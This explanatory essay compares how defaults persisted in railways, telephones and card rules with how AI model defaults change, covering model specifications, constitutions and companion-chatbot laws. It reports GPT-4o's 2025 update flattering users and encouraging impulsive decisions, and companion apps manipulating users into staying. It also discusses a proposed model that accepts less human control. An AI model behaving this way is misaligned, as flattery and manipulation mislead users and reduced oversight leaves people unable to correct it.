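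The conversion, the best-known coordinated switch in railway history, overturned the South's default but strengthened Stephenson's gauge, which came from the first market, the mines. Stephenson's gauge won because more railways had copied it early on, especially in the Northeast and Midwest, where most of the traffic began or ended. Puffert reports that most railway engineers now would prefer a somewhat wider gauge but expect only a small improvement from one, so keeping Stephenson's has done little harm.

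### Telephones and idle gossip

American telephone companies at first sold mainly to businesses, doctors and pharmacies. Many of their managers had come from the telegraph industry and expected people to use the telephone as they used the telegraph, for short, practical messages. The sociologist Claude Fischer told WNYC Studios that the companies discouraged chatting for about half a century, partly through notices in telephone directories.

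People chatted anyway. Smithsonian magazine's *Texting Isn’t the First New Technology Thought to Impair Social Skills* reports that in 1909 a telephone company manager found that 30% of calls were "idle gossip" and lasted 7.5 minutes on average. If the other calls averaged two minutes, gossip took up about 60% of total talking time. Where customers paid a flat rate, the company earned nothing extra from it.

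Some telephone companies stopped discouraging social calls earlier than others. A Californian firm was advertising the telephone as a cure for farm wives' loneliness by 1911. AT&T, the dominant company, followed in the 1920s, after managers from marketing and journalism had replaced those from the telegraph business. The new managers had also noticed that cars, which people bought largely for pleasure, were spreading much faster than telephones. One of them said that discouraging social calls was like telling drivers not to use their cars on Sundays.

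Fischer (1990), in *"Gardez le contact!" L'industrie du téléphone découvre la sociabilité*, credits consumers alone with making the telephone sociable. That seems too strong, since his own account also includes the influence of new managers and competition from cars. A conference paper, *Disciplining Telephone Users*, argues that by the 1920s the companies had largely succeeded in training the public to answer promptly, follow the expected scripts and make calls efficiently.

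Both accounts can be right. People seem to have accepted advice on how to make a call, which few felt strongly about, and ignored advice on what to discuss. That advice was also easy to ignore, because a telephone carried gossip as well as it carried orders for coal, and two friends could chat without anyone else having to change.

### Four routes to change

Railways and telephones show three ways to overcome a default: an adapter, a coordinated switch, and users who ignore what the makers intended. Graphics chips show a fourth, which is a larger second market. Nvidia redesigned its chips once scientists and AI companies could pay for it. All four ways are possible with AI agents, though they suit different kinds of default.

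For AI agents, the usual adapter is an instruction. A company that builds an office agent on a model trained mostly for programmers can tell the agent to show users every email before sending it. This is quick, but it leaves the model's habit in place, as with GPT-5.5's goblins. Every company with the same problem also has to discover it and write its own instruction. Railway adapters sometimes prolonged differences in gauge and sometimes helped end them. For example, the third rail on one long route in New York let more than 20 connecting companies change gauge when it suited them.

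Coordination matters most for shared formats such as MCP. The Agentic AI Foundation gives companies a place to agree on changes, as the cartel did for the railways, but it doesn't set prices. A developer can change its model's habits by retraining it, without asking other companies.

Office workers could form a second market that pays for agents that suit them better. Because retraining a model is easier than redesigning a chip, this market would not need to be as large, relative to the first, as Nvidia's second market was.

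Programmers have already used Claude Code, a coding agent, for research, slides and email, and Anthropic built Cowork partly in response. But this changed what people used the agent for more than how it behaved. Telephone users could talk for as long as they liked, whereas someone who uses a coding agent to write letters can tell it to ask more questions but can't remove the model's tendency not to ask. They may not even know the tendency exists.

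### Defaults that developers put in writing

Behaviour specifications make some of an AI model's defaults adjustable. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by who gives them, in what it calls a chain of command, with OpenAI's rules first. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* explains that companies building products on the model can customise its behaviour within those rules, and users can do so within the limits those companies set. A default applies when none of them has given a relevant instruction.

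Suppose an OpenAI model asks by default before it buys anything. A travel company could let its agent book refundable tickets without asking, and a customer could tell the agent to ask every time. Neither could get it to do anything OpenAI prohibits for everyone.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude also has a few fixed prohibitions, including a ban on helping to make biological weapons, and lets companies and users adjust much of the rest. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that Anthropic uses the document directly in training, to produce synthetic data and to rank Claude's answers. A change to the text can therefore change the next model. The constitution covers only Anthropic's mainline, general-purpose models (Mor, Abend and colleagues, *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*), so a specialised model can have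 different defaults.

OpenAI has revised its Model Spec often. It published the first version in May 2024 and a major update in February 2025, which strengthened the commitment to customisation, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. Further versions followed, including one in October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe the August 2026 update, which clarified how a model should relate to teenagers and added a section on being clear about the model's abilities and limits. OpenAI also removed guidance written for models that could not yet reason step by step before answering. The guidance was no longer needed, and removing it did not require anyone to buy new equipment.

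Anthropic made a very large change in January 2026, when it replaced its first constitution, published in May 2023. It did so because Claude struggled to apply the original instructions to situations they didn't mention, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI 'constitution' for Claude* (2026). *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the new version moves away from a simple list of rules. Much of the 84-page document explains Anthropic's reasons.

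Frequent revisions are only weak evidence that behaviour changes as often. Many clarify what OpenAI already wanted, and a model may not follow the text. An adjustable default also stays in place until somebody changes it, and few people will write instructions about when an agent should interrupt them. The companies that build products on a model will probably make most of these choices for their users.

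### Three kinds of inertia

Forethought argues that AI behaviour will be hard to change even where models don't inherit it from earlier models through training. It describes three other kinds of inertia, which come from companies, from users and software developers, and from public norms.

Institutional inertia arises because a company builds agreement, training methods and experience around one specification. Lawyers, safety researchers and executives all have to accept a rewrite. The existing behaviour has also been used in billions of conversations, so its faults are mostly known, while new behaviour could fail in unexpected ways. Forethought therefore expects companies to make small changes. OpenAI's August 2026 update fits this expectation. Anthropic's rewrite was a larger change, though it came more than two and a half years after the original.

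Forethought worries most about a period in which AI systems do AI research so quickly that models improve greatly every week. Developers might then keep the old specification for far more capable models because they had no time to reconsider it. AI could help them write a new one, though Forethought expects it to be better at research with measurable results than at judging how a model should behave, and developers might not trust a model to write its successor's rules. Nobody has seen such a period, so this is more a warning about time pressure than a forecast.

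The second kind of inertia comes from people who are used to a model and from software that relies on it. A homework app may depend on its model to refuse harmful requests. If the next model did not refuse them, the app's maker would have to add a filter. Forethought compares such assumptions to technical standards on the web, which have lasted for decades because so much software depends on them. This inertia affects only existing uses of AI, so it should still be weak for most kinds of agent.

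Norm-setting inertia comes from what the public knows and expects. If everyone knows that chatbots treat politicians impartially, a company that made its chatbot favour one of them would face protests and lose customers. Forethought thinks this inertia mostly protects behaviour that people consider good. It doesn't protect behaviour that few people have noticed, such as how often an agent asks for permission.

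### Two changes to GPT-4o

GPT-4o is a good test of these ideas because OpenAI changed it twice and users objected both times. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated the model, then ChatGPT's default. The new version flattered people, praised bad ideas, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. Users posted examples online, and three days after the update OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

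OpenAI said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the other rewards that limited flattery. The update did well in the company's automated tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers thought the model's manner was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific pre-release test for flattery and released the update anyway.

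The reversal was easy because OpenAI still had the old model and could decide alone, and because anyone could see the fault in an ordinary conversation. People also had only a few days to get used to the new behaviour.

ChatGPT users had had over a year to get used to GPT-4o when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025. Many protested, and some said they had lost a friend. Within days OpenAI gave paying subscribers the old model back. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. With more than 800 million weekly users, that could still have meant several hundred thousand people. Users protested again, but OpenAI kept to its decision.

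Forethought cites GPT-4o as an example of how users' habits make a model hard to drop, but those habits delayed its removal by only six months, and new users got GPT-5 by default throughout. GPT-4o's users had more effect on later models. OpenAI said their feedback had shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which also let people choose a warmer style. Because people could choose, as with Anthropic's separate models for security work, one group's preference didn't have to become everyone's default.

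The defence of GPT-4o is better evidence about chatbots than about agents, because its defenders were attached to its personality. People seem unlikely to become attached to a permission setting in the same way. With agents, habit could matter more because users don't want to lose convenience. Someone used to an agent that sends emails by itself would notice every extra click if the next version asked first.

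### When a behaviour becomes a legal duty

The main chatbots told people that they were AI, and suggested crisis lines to users who mentioned suicide, before any law on companion chatbots required it. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require companies that offer AI companions to have a procedure for responding to talk of suicide. In New York, companies must also remind users at least every three hours that the companion isn't human. California requires such reminders, with a suggestion to take a break, when the company knows that the user is a minor.

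These laws make useful behaviour harder to drop. The companion apps that tried to keep people talking after they said goodbye had a commercial reason to do so, which a voluntary standard would not remove. But a law also preserves details that legislators had to guess at. If researchers found that a reminder after 30 minutes worked much better than one after three hours, a company could add the earlier reminder but would still have to give the three-hour one that the law requires.

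A law written for one market can reach others. California's law excludes bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service or technical help, but its definition could cover a general chatbot that people treat as a friend. Card networks similarly extended a rule for catalogue companies to the whole web. Legislators can undo such a rule, as they partly did in Europe, but they work far more slowly than OpenAI did in April 2025.

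### Will competition decide how AI behaves?

In *The importance of AI character* (2026), William MacAskill and Tom Davidson, who also work at Forethought, go further than the case for inertia and argue that early choices could lead to quite different stable outcomes. They define an AI's character as its lasting tendencies in situations that involve ethics or conflicting aims, whether these tendencies come from the model or from the software around it.

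Their main example is whether AI systems should mostly obey or act on ethical judgement. The public has no firm view yet, and people will form one partly from the systems they use. If they get used to AI with ethical commitments, they may be horrified by a system that helps with something cruel but legal. If they come to see AI as a tool, the same help will seem normal. Companies will build what people expect. Regulation, training data, employees' habits and older models that help develop new ones could reinforce either outcome.

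The objection they take most seriously is that competition will undo these early choices. Companies need models that customers like and governments accept, so a character that loses them much business won't last. Customers will also tell AI systems what to do, and those who dislike a model's ethical limits can get around them with clever prompts or further training.

MacAskill and Davidson accept that this greatly narrows the possibilities, but think more than one remains. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok differ noticeably, and all have found users. Competition also has little effect on how a model behaves in situations that rarely arise, such as an attempted coup, or on details that customers barely care about. And people often give an AI a task without deciding exactly what they want, so its character can affect the result.

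The history of the telephone suggests that users overturn some defaults and leave others in place. Telephone companies could not stop people from chatting, which customers wanted and would eventually pay for, but they did influence how people answered and spoke. Early choices about AI may likewise last where users have no strong preference. Whether an agent asks before acting is probably a mixed case, because people care more about interruptions, which they experience every day, than about rare mistakes. Competition could therefore favour agents that ask too little.

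Personal assistants might also affect what people want. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model an assistant that keeps a record of its user's values and updates it at each step:

new record = (1 − λ) × old record + λ × user's current values.

If λ is 0.1 and the user's position moves from 0 to 1 and stays there, the record reaches only 0.65 after ten steps. In the full model, the assistant also draws the user back towards the record. An assistant that follows an old record too closely can keep people's values from adapting when circumstances change. Tomašev and colleagues prefer assistants that adapt more readily. Their results come from equations and simulated users, so they show how this kind of lock-in could work but don't measure its strength.

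### Preparing alternatives and watching for first defaults

The first of Forethought's two main proposals is to prepare for changes that a developer might one day need to make quickly. The developer could write an alternative specification, build the training data and tests for it, and try it on a small internal model or in a limited release.

Forethought's leading candidate is a model that relies more on its own idea of what is good and accepts less human control. Forethought acknowledges that others dispute whether this is wise. Their objection is reasonable, since people might be unable to correct such a model if its judgement proved bad. The proposal is more convincing for modest changes. For example, a developer could collect office tasks in which an agent should stop and ask, train a small model on them, and measure how much coding ability it loses. This would cost little and would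 help show how far programmers' preferences affect other work.

Preparation also made the railways' two-day switch possible. The companies agreed on the details four months ahead and adjusted some of their locomotives and cars in the weeks before. But the effects of changing an AI model's behaviour are harder to predict than those of moving rails three inches closer together. GPT-4o's flattering update passed OpenAI's tests, so a prepared alternative would still need a gradual release and an easy way to reverse it.

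The second proposal is to take particular care when a new ability is about to get its first default, which Forethought calls a "wet cement" moment. One example is how an agent treats people it doesn't work for. Forethought notes that Claude, when running a vending machine, might give a polite customer far too good a deal or bargain extremely hard. Nobody has settled how honest such an agent should be with the other side, or how far its user may tell it to mislead them. A second example is how an assistant with a camera should handle what it can infer from someone's living room.

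Choosing defaults carefully takes little effort early on, but that is when developers know least about later users. In 1832 a writer in the *American Rail-road Journal* warned that different gauges would cause endless delays once the lines met, and suggested that a few states or large railways could set a standard. Nobody did, because most builders did not expect their lines to meet. AI developers are in a better position because there are only a few leading ones, and they can watch how people use their products from the first day.

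They also don't need to find the best default right away if they choose one that is easy to change later. An email agent that starts by writing drafts can begin sending them once it has proved reliable, and few users will complain. Taking that freedom away after people have come to rely on it would be much harder, even if the agent's mistakes had become obvious.

### Tapes, card rules and AI models

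AI's defaults are easier to change than those of the older technologies, and changing them often requires only one company's agreement. It is much less certain whether anyone sees the need to change them.

| Default | Cost of changing it | Who notices a poor fit | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tape format | A new machine and new tapes for every household | Buyers who compare machines | Manufacturers, film companies, shops and households |
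| Card liability rule | Little to rewrite, but banks would take on merchants' losses | Merchants, at every chargeback | Card networks and banks, or legislators |
| Model's habit | Retraining and testing, often as part of the next model | Users, if it shows in conversation | The developer |
| Harness setting | Very little | Users, if they know the setting exists | The developer, an employer or the user |
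| Shared agent format | Updates to thousands of connectors and many harnesses | Mostly the programmers who build on it | Many companies |

The card rule shows that a default can last even when changing it would cost little. The merchants who wanted to change the rule had no say, and the banks that had a say would have lost money from the change. An AI developer could likewise keep a default because its most profitable customers like it, even if retraining the model would be easy. But it has less excuse than the card networks had, because it can usually give programmers and office workers different settings without making either group worse off.

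Poor visibility is harder to deal with. A household could see that a one-hour tape had stopped before the end of a film, and a merchant could read the amount of each chargeback. But an office worker whose agent guessed instead of asking may never find out. If the agent sends a confidential file to the wrong person, the first to suffer may be the client whose details are in it, and the developer probably does not collect ratings or complaints from that client.
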